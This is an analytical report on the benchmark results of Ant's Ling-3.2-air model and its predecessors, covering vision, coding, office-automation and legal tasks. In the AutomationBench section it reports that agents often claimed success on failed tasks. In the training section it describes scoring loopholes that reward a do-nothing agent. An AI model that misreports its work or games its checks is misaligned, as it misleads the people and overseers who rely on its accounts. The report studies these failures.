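Ant reports that adding vision to Ling-3.0-flash improved its text performance. Developers often worry that adding vision will make a model worse at text, because the new training changes weights that the old tasks depend on. Ling-3.0-flash-VL scored 42 and Ling-3.0-flash 38 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several mostly text-based tests into one score. inclusionAI concludes that adding visual abilities "further improves its overall intelligence performance", and 杨 reports that Ant credits joint training for the gain.

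Images could plausibly help, because charts and diagrams contain information that text often leaves out, and a model trained to check its work against a screenshot might learn to check its work more generally. But the two models differ in more than their exposure to images. Ling-3.0-flash-VL is the later model and probably had more training in total. Ant may also have given it better examples of reasoning and tool use, or more training on tasks with automatic feedback. OpenRouter's *inclusionAI*, a catalogue page for the September model, describes it as "further strengthening its language capabilities while adding native visual perception", which could refer to separate work on language.

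Some of the gain could also come from the tasks in the tests. If a task produces a document or a web page, a model that can look at the result has an advantage even with text-only instructions. Differences in settings and ordinary variation between runs might explain part of a four-point gap.

The scores are good evidence that Ant added vision without damaging the model's text ability overall, but weak evidence that the images caused the improvement. To isolate the effect of images, Ant would have to train two copies of one Ling-3.0-flash checkpoint with the same amount of computation, one on text alone and the other on text and images. It has not published such an experiment.

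### BabyVision and MathVision

IT之家 lists three tests in which Ling-3.2-air works from images and improves on the September model:

| Test | Ling-3.0-flash-VL | Ling-3.2-air |
|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 51.80 | 66.49 |
| MathVision, with a code interpreter | 84.31 | 95.66 |
| Vision2Web | 57.69 | 80.73 |

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) tests basic visual skills that children develop early. It has 388 questions of 22 types, such as following one line through a tangle, finding the odd one out, matching an object to its shadow and imagining a shape from another side. The types are based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, and the benchmark excludes images that require much reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts independently checked each question. About two-thirds of the questions have no answer options, which makes guessing harder.

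Adults averaged 94.1 on the test. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model that Chen and colleagues tried in January 2026, scored 49.7, lower than six-year-old children. On following lines, it scored 13, compared with 89.5 for adults. Such tasks are hard to put into words, and a model like Ling-3.2-air reasons step by step in words. To follow a line that a person could trace with a finger, the model has to describe where the line goes each time it crosses another.

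Ling-3.2-air's score corresponds to about 258 correct answers, compared with 201 for its predecessor and 365 for an average adult, which closes about a third of the predecessor's gap to adults. Despite this large improvement, it still gets a third of these simple questions wrong, which matters if a user wants it to trace a wiring diagram or count similar parts. Some of the gain may be specific to the test. The questions are public, and any developer could collect similar examples for training, as Chen and colleagues did when they gathered 1,400 to study its effect.

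MathVision is a test of about 3,000 mathematics competition problems that include a diagram or picture. In Ant's version, the model can write and run code, so it can calculate exactly or try many cases. Ling-3.2-air makes 72% fewer errors than its predecessor, but the score depends on programming and mathematics as well as vision. The problems have also been public since 2024, so some may have been in the training data. The model gets fewer than 5% of the answers wrong, so the test can hardly measure further progress.

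The difference between 95.66 and 66.49 fits a pattern that Chen and colleagues describe, in which models do well on image questions that require education but badly on those that require only looking at the image. This is partly because the text of a question can reveal a lot about the answer. They cite an earlier finding that a model could score 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, without seeing the images.

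### Vision2Web

*Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has 193 tasks in which a model must build a website that matches pictures of the finished pages. The tasks are based on real websites. In 100 of them, the model reproduces a single page for desktop, tablet and phone screens. In another 66, it builds several linked pages that respond to clicks. The remaining 27 also require a working back end, for example to log users in and store their data.

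Two other models grade the finished site. One operates it, following steps that experts wrote, and records which functions work. The other compares screenshots with the original pictures, block by block. Human checkers agreed with 218 of 250 verdicts on functions, or 87%. The visual grader's rankings correlated at 0.66 with people's rankings, compared with 0.78 between one person's rankings and another's. Both graders are reliable enough to show large differences between models, but not differences of a point or two.

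Claude Opus 4.5 did best overall in He and colleagues' main test, scoring 53.4 on single pages, 56.6 on linked pages and 48.0 on complete sites. Ling-3.2-air's 80.73 is far higher, but Ant gives only one figure, while He and colleagues report the three levels separately. How the levels are averaged can make a big difference. For example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's scores of 55.8, 35.2 and 17.2 average 43 if every task counts equally and 36 if every level does.

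When Ant launched the much larger Ling-3.2-flash, it reported scores of 85.86 for that model and 80.20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to 杨 (2026), in *百灵大模型 Ling 3.2 Flash 发布*. Ling-3.2-air's reported score is therefore half a point higher than Claude Opus 5's, a lead well within the uncertainty of the marking. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that runs the model during the test. GPT-5, for example, scored 16.5 on complete sites in one harness and 34.1 in another. Scores from different dates may not be comparable either, because He and colleagues plan to replace the marking models every quarter. Ling-3.2-air's 23-point gain over its predecessor is much too large to be explained by marking errors, provided Ant tested both models in the same way.

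### Correcting a web page by looking at it

Ant trained the September model to work in a loop of observing, acting, verifying and correcting. Building a web page from a picture shows how this works:

1. The user supplies a picture of the page, which the encoder turns into tokens.
2. The model writes the code for the page.
3. The harness opens the page in a browser and sends back a screenshot.
4. The model compares the screenshot with the original picture and changes the code where they differ.

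The last two steps repeat until the model finds nothing more to fix. Without the loop, the model would have to predict how a browser will lay out the page from the code alone, and a small mistake near the top can push everything below it out of place. Each new screenshot at 1280 by 720 pixels adds 880 tokens to the history, so ten rounds add 8,800 tokens plus the code.

The model may not notice, and so not correct, a button that is three pixels too far left, because the error may barely change the list of numbers for its block. A screenshot of a tall page, at 1440 by 6000 pixels, exceeds the encoder's limit, and shrinking it reduces 14-pixel text to about 10 pixels. The harness can avoid this by sending the page in sections. A study by He and colleagues found that models did worse on larger and denser pictures, and that common faults included misaligned layouts, wrong sizes and wrong colours.

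Other faults do not appear in a screenshot. For example, a registration form can look perfect but fail to save anything. To detect this, the model has to fill in the form, reload the page and check whether the data are still there. He et al. found that the stronger models often completed most of a site but made mistakes in storing data or passing them between its parts.

There is some outside evidence that the September model was already good at turning pictures into web pages. 杨 reports that it scored higher than GPT-5.4 on Image-to-WebDev Arena under the code name "linthium". Ant has not published scores with and without the correction loop, so it is unclear how much the loop contributes.

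### No published score for video

Neither IT之家 nor Local Model Watch lists a video score for Ling-3.2-air. For the September model, inclusionAI says VideoRoPE supports finding events, answering questions about long videos and editing clips, but its description gives no figures for these tasks. Ant has published video scores for other models, including Ming-Lite-Omni, which scored 67.0 on VideoMME, a general test of video understanding, and 56.6 on LongVideoBench, with 128 frames from each video.

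BabyVision, MathVision and Vision2Web all use still images, so high scores on them are weak evidence that a model can follow events over time. A team that wants to use Ling-3.2-air for video could start by testing it on their own clips, with questions about the order of events or about something visible for only a second or two. Repeating the questions with longer clips would show how quickly accuracy falls as the context window fills.

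## Scores on coding and on office work done with tools

The largest gains that Ant reports for Ling-3.2-air are on tests in which the model uses tools. The best evidence comes from three tests that Artificial Analysis, a company that measures models from many developers, runs under the same conditions for each model:

| Test | Ling-3.0-flash-VL | Ling-3.2-air | Best score, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
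| AutomationBench-AA | 15.7% | 61% | 79.3% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 987 | 1340 | 1811 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0% | 27% | 67.2% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

The tasks in AutomationBench-AA and AA-Briefcase are private, so Ant cannot have run those tests itself and would have found it hard to train on them. Terminal-Bench's tasks are public, but the 27% score probably comes from Artificial Analysis too, because Ling-3.2-air has a score on the company's Intelligence Index, which includes Terminal-Bench.

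### AutomationBench-AA

AutomationBench (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) comes from Zapier, a company whose software moves data between business applications. It tests whether an agent can carry out requests that involve several applications, such as a customer database, an inbox and a spreadsheet. Shepard and Salimans started from workflows that Zapier's customers had found hard to automate. They used language models to draft similar tasks with invented data, then made the easy ones harder by adding irrelevant records, near-identical names and business rules that override one another. To check that the tasks were solvable, they told models which functions to use, but not the values to enter. With these hints, even small models solved about 80 to 100% of the tasks.

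Zapier has published 600 tasks and keeps the rest private. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes a test on 657 of the private tasks, which cover finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. The tasks involve 40 simulated applications, and nearly 12,000 automatic checks, about 18 per task, determine the scores.

The agent has two tools. One searches the documentation of about 500 functions and returns the five best matches. The other sends a request to an application to read or change its data. The agent receives a single message, cannot ask questions, and has up to 50 turns.

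### A sample workflow

In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team under the company's routing policy. The request also tells it to confirm the customer's tier, convert currencies if necessary and check for open support escalations. A careful agent could proceed like this:

1. It looks up the deal in the customer database and finds three similar records, for Meridian Corp, Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. Only the first is correct, and its value is €120,000.
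2. It looks up the tier in a spreadsheet. A row from December gives "Mid-Market" and one from January gives "Enterprise", so it uses the newer one.
3. It finds two exchange rates, 1.10 and 1.30. The newer one gives 120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000.
4. It searches the inbox for the routing policy. News of Enterprise deals goes to the executive team, and also to the escalation team if the customer has an urgent support case open.
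5. It looks for such a case. There is one, but Zapier has attached it to Meridian's parent company, so the agent has to follow the link between the two accounts.
6. It marks the deal as won and sends both emails, with the amount and the tier.

Six checks then examine the data in the applications, not the agent's account of its work. Three check that the right deal is marked as won and that each of the two teams has received a correct email. The other three check that no email went to teams the agent might have chosen by mistake.

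Artificial Analysis calls the required changes objectives and the prohibitions guardrails. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which sets out the company's methods, a task scores zero if the agent breaks any guardrail. Otherwise it scores the share of objectives that the agent met. Zapier is stricter and counts a task only if every check passes. The two rules give these results for the Meridian task:

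| What the agent does | Artificial Analysis | Zapier |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 100% | pass |
| Misses the support case and sends only the first email | 67% | fail |
| Uses the old exchange rate in both emails | 33% | fail |
| Everything correctly, but also emails the head of sales | 0% | fail |
| Nothing | 0% | fail |

### What a score of 61% means

TechNode describes the 61% as a task completion rate, but a half-finished task can add to the score, so Ling-3.2-air probably completes well under 61% of the tasks in full. The leading models score in the high seventies under Artificial Analysis' rule. On Zapier's stricter measure, the best model in each of the six business areas scores between 43% and 68%, with an average of 58%.

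A task with a guardrail violation adds nothing to the score, so Ling-3.2-air broke no guardrail in at least 61% of the tasks. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 15.7% for its predecessor.

The rule also magnifies improvements. For example, a model that avoids violations in 33% of tasks and meets 47% of the objectives in those tasks scores about 16%. If those rates rise to 76% and 80%, the score almost quadruples to 61%, although neither rate has increased by a factor of more than 2.3. Ant's figures don't show how much of the actual gain came from meeting more objectives and how much came from fewer violations.

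Violations are common even among the best models. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 48.6%, although it met 73% of all objectives. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* shows that by late November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was meeting 94% and scoring 77.8%. Gemini 4 Neon led with 79.3%, and Gemini 4 Argon had led in October with 78%.

Ling-3.2-air is 18 points behind the leader but far ahead of July's best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which scored 27.8%. Its gain over its predecessor is much too large to be chance, because with 657 tasks the standard error of a score is at most about two points.

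Shepard and Salimans found that when agents failed, they usually claimed to have succeeded, which none of these scores measure. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in their test, did this in 72% of its failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did it in 91%. Agents often handled some items on a list and then summarized the job as if they had done all of them. Nobody has published this figure for Ling-3.2-air, so a company using it should check the actual records rather than rely on the agent's summary.

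### AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase tests longer assignments that end in a document, such as a financial model, a memo or a board presentation. Its 91 tasks belong to four simulated projects, in data science, product management, banking operations and industrial strategy. Each project lasts several weeks, with two to five tasks a week, but the agent does each task without seeing its work on earlier ones.

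The tasks are difficult because of their source material. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports nearly 2,000 files, with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other. An agent may need to combine hundreds of files for one task. It has up to 500 turns and can run code, but has no internet access.

The final score combines three kinds of grading. The first checks each task against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether the agent used the correct evidence. For the other two, a judge compares two models' work on the same task and picks the one with the better analysis or the more professional presentation. The judges are language models. Artificial Analysis draws them from panels of three, with one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce any bias toward a judge's own model family. The judge that checks the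 criteria is given the finished document but not the source files, so it can miss invented facts.

### How Elo ratings work

Artificial Analysis combines the three kinds of grading into an Elo rating, a measure first used for chess players. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If model A is d points above model B, its expected win rate is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>).

Two equally rated models each win half the time. Ling-3.2-air has a rating of 1340 and its predecessor 987, so d is 353 and

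E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−0.88</sup>) ≈ 1 / 1.13 ≈ 0.88.

Ling-3.2-air should win about 88% of comparisons with the older September model. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting GPT-5.5's score, at medium reasoning effort, to 1000. Against GPT-5.5, the September model has an expected win rate of 48% and Ling-3.2-air has one of 88%.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, is rated 1811, one point below its rating in October. It is 471 points ahead of Ling-3.2-air, which gives Ling-3.2-air an expected win rate of 6% against it. The ratings of the leading models are uncertain by about 10 points either way, far too little to affect this comparison.

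The 88% is a prediction from the combined rating, and a count of actual wins could differ. Part of the rating comes from the pass-or-fail criteria, which Artificial Analysis converts into artificial matches between models. The company also fits the ratings with Crowd-BT, a method that allows for mistakes by the judges. If a judge picked the better work only 90% of the time, a model with a true win rate of 88% would win

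0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 ≈ 80%

of the judged comparisons.

A high rating also doesn't mean the work is good enough to use. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in June, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models often overlooked relevant files or submitted unusable documents, or none at all, while stronger ones more often missed a requirement. A model can therefore gain many points just by reliably producing a usable file, which may explain some of Ling-3.2-air's gain.

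The gain may also come from the model checking how its own pages look. In June, the two models with the best presentation scores viewed images of their documents 21 and 12 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever did. Ling-3.2-air and its predecessor can both view images, so image input alone cannot explain the gain, but the newer model may have learned to use it more.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

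The terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench include repairing software, administering a server, processing data and training a small model. In an earlier version, described in *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026), each task has its own simulated computer, a solution written by a person and a set of tests. The agent passes a task only if its work passes every test.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. Its developers gave agents eight hours for each task so that slow models would rarely fail for lack of time. They removed eight tasks from the previous version and corrected 19. Two of the removed tasks had become too easy, and two had public solutions. Scores on version 4.0 aren't comparable with scores on version 2.1, which Ant used for its July and September models.

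Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, or 198 attempts in total. Local Model Watch reports a rise from 0% to 27%, or from no successful attempts to about 53. The standard error of the new score is between three and six points, depending on how often the three attempts at a task have the same result. The true success rate could be as low as 20%, but the improvement is real. The September model may have been better than its 0% score suggests, since an attempt that passes nine tests out of ten counts as a failure.

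Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The gap between Ling-3.2-air and these models is much wider than on AutomationBench-AA.

The context window may contribute to that gap. The harness, mini-swe-agent, never shortens the history, and an agent can take up to 500 steps. If Ling-3.2-air used all 500, its window of 262,144 tokens would leave an average of about 520 tokens per step for reasoning, commands and output. A single long error message can exceed that. A harness that summarized the history, like the one Ant used to test web research in July, might produce a higher score.

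### Comparison with a larger model

Thinking Machines, an American developer, announced Inkling 2 Small in early November. It has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, so it is nearly five times as large as Ling-3.2-air and does about three times as much computation per token. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives its scores on the same three tests, along with some for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort:

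| Test | Ling-3.2-air | Inkling 2 Small | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | 61% | 46% | not given |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 1340 | 1527 | 1439 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 27% | 13% | 30% |

Ling-3.2-air is ahead of the larger model on workflows and terminal tasks, which have right answers that a program can check. It is behind on AA-Briefcase, where judgement and presentation also count. Its expected win rate against Inkling 2 Small on that benchmark is about 25%.

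### SWE-bench Pro

Ant also reports a large gain in programming. SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, gives an agent a real code repository and a description of a fault or a missing feature. The agent edits the code, and tests check that the change works and nothing else has broken. Ling-3.2-air scored 58.28, compared with 26.40 for Ling-3.0-flash-VL, according to IT之家. Artificial Analysis doesn't run this test, so both scores are almost certainly Ant's own.

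Ling-3.0-flash, the text model from July, reportedly scored 56.6 on SWE-bench Pro in August. If so, Ling-3.2-air is less than two points better. The public part of the test has 731 tasks, so each score has a standard error of nearly two points, and the difference could easily be chance.

The score of 56.6 is plausible because Ant named SWE-bench Pro as one of Ling-3.0-flash's strengths, which it would be unlikely to do for a score in the twenties. But it is unclear why the September model did so much worse. Training on images may have made it worse at programming, or Ant may have tested it under harder conditions.

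Ant ran Ling-3.0-flash in OpenHands, an open-source harness for coding agents, with prompts it had tailored to the test. The model could write up to 32,000 tokens at a time and had a context window of 256K tokens. IT之家 gives no harness or settings for the two newer scores. A model can fail tasks it could otherwise solve if the harness expects commands in a different format. If Ant ran the September model in a harness with an unfamiliar command format, the score of 26.40 may understate its ability.

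A 30-point loss would also be surprising because the September model scored higher overall than Ling-3.0-flash on the Intelligence Index. The model is therefore unlikely to have become worse in general, though it could still have become worse at editing large repositories.

On either explanation, the rise of 32 points is a poor measure of progress since the summer. Part of it, and perhaps nearly all, only brought the model back to the level of Ling-3.0-flash. The rise still matters to users because Ling-3.2-air can also read images. In September, anyone who wanted to program and work with images had to accept weaker programming or use two models. All three models have public weights, so rerunning them in one harness would settle the question.

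### Humanity's Last Exam and SkillsBench

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions that experts wrote in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Each has a definite answer, and a language model usually checks whether the response matches it. Here the July model confirms the gain:

| Test | Ling-3.0-flash (July) | Ling-3.0-flash-VL (September) | Ling-3.2-air (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
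| SWE-bench Pro | 56.6 (reported) | 26.40 | 58.28 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 22.7 | 21.96 | 31.42 |

The July and September models did about equally well, so Ling-3.2-air is not just recovering an ability that its predecessor lost. It would have answered about 220 more questions correctly than Ling-3.0-flash on the full set, which is large enough that the standard error is only about one point.

The questions have been public since early 2025, so some may be in the training data. The score also depends on whether a model can search the web or run code, and IT之家 doesn't report these conditions. If Ant changed them between models, part of the gain would come from that change.

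The best models are far ahead of Ling-3.2-air. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% of those that mainly require knowledge. A small model is likely to do especially badly on the knowledge questions because it has fewer parameters in which to store facts. Ant acknowledged that it gave up some general knowledge in Ling-3.0-flash, and Ling-3.2-air is no larger.

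SkillsBench tests whether an agent can use "skills", folders of written instructions and sometimes small programs for a particular kind of job. The score rose from 42.91 to 67.82. For Ling-3.0-flash, Ant used the coding harness Kilo Code, left out tasks that depend on outside services, and averaged three runs of the remaining 87. If it tested the newer models the same way, the 25-point gain is well outside the margin of error. Ant also produced these scores itself, and they are less precise than those on SWE-bench Pro because there are so few tasks.

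### Training in simulated environments

Since the architecture has not changed, the improvement must come mainly from training, which Ant has not described in a technical report. The best clue is how Ant trained Ling-3.0-flash, using more than 10,000 interactive environments for coding, research and general agent work. Ling-3.2-air probably had similar training, with more environments, better ones or longer training in them.

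An environment is a simulated workplace with tools, a task and a program that scores the result. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. In GRPO, a common method, the developer compares each attempt with others at the same task:

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a model attempts the Meridian task eight times and succeeds twice. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of the tokens it wrote in the failed ones.

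If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Partial credit helps because one failed attempt can then score higher than another. Zapier says developers can train models on AutomationBench this way, using the share of checks passed as the score.

Partial credit also makes scoring mistakes easier to exploit. In the Meridian task, three of the six checks only forbid emails, so they pass before the agent does anything. If training rewarded every passed check, an agent that did nothing would get half the credit. Shepard and Salimans trained models on their own tasks to look for such loopholes, then closed the ones they found. Prime Intellect, whose software they used, calls evaluation quality the hardest part of the project, since the scoring has to distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished.

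The pattern of Ling-3.2-air's gains fits this kind of training. A fair way to compare gains from different starting points is by the odds of success, or the success rate divided by the failure rate. Compared with the September model, the odds rose by a factor of 2.8 on SkillsBench and 1.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests knowledge and reasoning more than long sequences of actions. The rating gain on AA-Briefcase corresponds to a factor of 7.6.

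Ant may also have trained the model directly on Zapier's 600 public tasks. These tasks use the same kinds of application as the private ones, so a model trained on them could learn where a policy is likely to be and which records are decoys. There is no evidence that Ant did this, and doing so would be legitimate. But if it did, a company whose software differs from Zapier's simulations might see a smaller improvement than the score suggests.

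Distillation, in which the small model trains on examples of agent work from Ling-3.2-flash, could produce a similar pattern and would avoid the problem of tasks that the small model never completes. Ant could have used either method or both, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

Ling-3.2-air may also have improved because it reasons for longer. Inkling 2 Small writes about four times as many tokens per task as its predecessor, and its score on AutomationBench-AA rose from 5% to 46%. If Ling-3.2-air improved partly in this way, some of the gain comes with longer waits and higher computing costs for users. Running it and the September model with the same token limit would show how much of the gain remains.

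## Complete success on a task, invented facts and overall rank

AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. Ling-3.2-air does much worse on two tests that count a task as complete only if the work meets every criterion on a list. On Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work, the model meets 87.7% of the criteria but completes only 8.3% of the tasks. That share falls to 0.8% when work with serious invented facts also counts as a failure. In the other test, GDP.pdf, models answer questions about long documents.

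### How Harvey LAB-AA works

Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. According to *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), the agent receives an instruction and a client's files for each task and has to produce a document for review, much as large law firms assign work. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, Harvey LAB-AA, on 120 private tasks, five in each of 24 areas of law.

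In a public example from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the agent receives about 20 files on the purchase of a company. It must report on contract clauses that apply if the company changes owner, such as one that lets a customer cancel. According to Clawdbytes (2026), this task has 57 criteria on nine legal issues that Harvey hid in the files. Harvey's criteria cover facts, citations, the severity of each risk, the money at stake, formatting and recommendations.

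The criterion pass rate is the share of all criteria that a model meets. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which it meets every criterion. A report that meets 56 of the 57 criteria scores 98% on the first measure and zero on the second. Harvey prefers the all-pass rate because a single missed risk could change the terms of a deal or come to light only after the deal closes.

Version 1.1 also checks each document for hallucinations, which are claims that the source files do not support. A single material hallucination, which Artificial Analysis defines as one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the task's score to zero. Minor hallucinations do not affect the score. Artificial Analysis added the check after Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly influenced which documents the professionals preferred.

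Three language models, from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Anthropic, judge every document. The score for a task is the share of the three that find every criterion met. The hallucination check removed nine-tenths of Ling-3.2-air's passes, lowering its score from 8.3% to 0.8%. If Ling-3.2-air attempted each task once, it received 360 verdicts, of which 30 were passes before the check and three after it. Those three could have come from one task that all three judges passed or from three tasks that only one judge passed.

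### Invented facts in legal work

Other models lose much less to the hallucination check. The table gives results for some of the leading models and for Ling-3.2-air:

| Model | Criteria met | All-pass rate after the check | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 94.4% | 20.8% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 93.8% | 15.0% | 0.06 | $6.35 |
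| Qwen4 Max | 91.2% | 9.4% | 0.36 | $7.85 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 96.0% | 8.9% | 1.68 | $3.43 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (medium) | 90.5% | 8.1% | 0.03 | $2.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 91.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 | $39.84 |
| Ling-3.2-air | 87.7% | 0.8% | not given | not given |

The most useful comparison is with GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort, which makes 0.03 material hallucinations per task. The check can therefore have failed it on at most about 3% of the tasks, and its all-pass rate before the check was between 8% and 11%, a range that includes Ling-3.2-air's 8.3%. The two models complete legal work about equally often, but most of Ling-3.2-air's complete documents contain something seriously wrong.

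Local Model Watch does not report how many hallucinations Ling-3.2-air produced, but the two all-pass rates allow a rough estimate. Nine in ten of its complete documents had at least one material hallucination. If its other documents were similar, it averaged at least 0.9 material hallucinations per task, about 30 times as many as OpenAI's best models. The estimate is based on only about ten documents, and complete documents may be longer than the rest, with more claims that could be wrong.

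The final 0.8% is also uncertain because it comes from one success in 120 tasks. The true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 4–5%. Even the top of that range is well below the leading models' rates.

Muse Spark 1.3, from Meta, has the highest criterion pass rate in the table and also the most hallucinations. A model that includes everything that might be relevant will satisfy more criteria, but will also make more claims that the files do not support.

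The check may also change which models rank highest. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports another run of Harvey's benchmark, with two judges and no separate check for hallucinations. Gemini 4 Argon leads that run with 27.1%, and GPT-6.2 Astra is twelfth with 16.3%. In Artificial Analysis' version, GPT-6.2 Astra is second and Gemini 4 Argon is not among the top 15 entries. The judges and the harness also differ, so the check may not be the only reason the rankings differ.

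Ant has not explained why Ling-3.2-air invents so many facts. Its architecture could contribute, since the linear-attention layers can lose exact details, such as a date or a sum of money, and the model may then write a plausible substitute. Training could also be responsible if it rewarded complete answers without checking them against the sources. The scores are consistent with either explanation. No score for the September model on this test has been published, so it is unclear whether the problem is getting better or worse.

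A law firm could reduce the risk by having a person or a second model compare each claim with its source file. This check would take time, and it would not catch anything the first model left out.

### From criteria to complete tasks

Simple arithmetic shows how a model can meet 87.7% of the criteria and complete so few tasks. If it has the same chance p of meeting each criterion, and the results are independent of one another, its chance of meeting all n criteria is p<sup>n</sup>. For 19 criteria,

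0.877<sup>19</sup> ≈ 0.083,

which matches the all-pass rate of 8.3% before the hallucination check. But the public task about the company purchase has 57 criteria, three times as many:

0.877<sup>57</sup> ≈ 0.0006.

At that rate, Ling-3.2-air would complete about one task in 1,800 and probably none of the 120, but it completed about ten. The private tasks may have fewer criteria than the public example. The results are also not independent, for two reasons.

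First, some tasks are easier than others. Suppose the model has a 96.9% chance of meeting each criterion in half of the tasks and a 78.5% chance in the other half, which still averages 87.7%. With 57 criteria per task, it would complete about 17% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, or 8.3% overall.

Second, criteria about the same issue tend to succeed or fail together. An agent that overlooks a clause cannot describe it, rate its severity or work out the money at stake. In the extreme case, the model would meet either all the criteria for an issue or none of them. The public task would then amount to nine independent chances, and

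0.877<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.31.

Ling-3.2-air's 8.3% lies between the two extremes of 0.06% and 31%.

Near the top of the scale, a small rise in the criterion pass rate can produce a large rise in the share of tasks completed. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), which covers an earlier version of the test, Claude Sonnet 5 met 90.1% of the criteria and completed 5.0% of the tasks, while Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% and completed 14.2%. A successor to Ling-3.2-air could complete many more tasks after a fairly modest improvement, provided it also invented fewer facts.

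Under the all-pass rate, a formatting mistake fails a task just as a missed risk does, and one faulty criterion can make a whole task impossible. Vals AI reports that Harvey recently removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its private tasks. If each was in a different task, no model could have completed 14% of the tasks. The all-pass rate also doesn't distinguish between weak models, since 13 of the 28 models in the July test completed no tasks.

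These faults affect every model, so they matter less for comparing models than for estimating how often the work is usable. The number of documents that missed only one or two criteria would help with that estimate, because a lawyer could fix those quickly. Artificial Analysis publishes such a "near-pass rate", but Local Model Watch does not give it for Ling-3.2-air. On average, the model misses about one criterion in eight, or seven in a task with 57. The reviewer does not know which seven and may have to read all the files to find out.

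### GDP.pdf

The data company Surge AI created GDP.pdf from questions that professionals ask about real documents. It has 100 tasks in ten fields, including finance, healthcare, law and engineering. The PDFs have 4,592 pages in total and the tasks have 1,275 criteria, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), or about 46 pages and 13 criteria per task. The model must combine evidence from text, tables, charts and footnotes and answer in a single turn without tools. Surge kept a question only if at least two leading models had got it seriously wrong, so low scores are expected.

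A medical example in Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* shows how strict the grading is. The question is which forms of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, are associated with mutations in a certain gene, and how they differ. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified the main form, its genetic cause and its symptoms, and met 10 of the 11 criteria. Its answer still failed because it listed a related condition as a separate form of the syndrome.

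Ling-3.2-air's all-pass rate is 16%, compared with 8.4% for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 100 tasks five times, so these rates correspond to 80 and 42 successes in 500 attempts. Repeating the tasks reduces the effect of luck in a single answer, but the sample is still only 100 tasks. The standard error of the new score is between about 1.6 and 3.7 percentage points, depending on how consistent the five attempts at each task are. Both models attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison more reliable than either score. The gain is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

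Ling-3.2-air gets everything right on a task about half as often as the leading models. In October, Meta's Muse Wonder Full had the highest score, 33%. Gemini 4 Neon now leads with 33.4%. GPT-6 Astra already had 33.2% in September, so the best score has hardly changed in three months. On Surge AI's own leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol is first with 35%.

Ant did not announce a criterion pass rate for GDP.pdf, but Surge has published both that and the all-pass rate for older models. Gemini 3.1 Pro met every criterion on 17% of the tasks and met 73% of the criteria on average. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 8% and 57%. If Ling-3.2-air follows the same pattern, it meets nearly three-quarters of the criteria, and its predecessor met around 60%. It would also be a poor assumption here that a model meets each criterion independently, since a model with a 73% chance of meeting each of 13 criteria would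 then complete only about 2% of the tasks, compared with Gemini's 17%.

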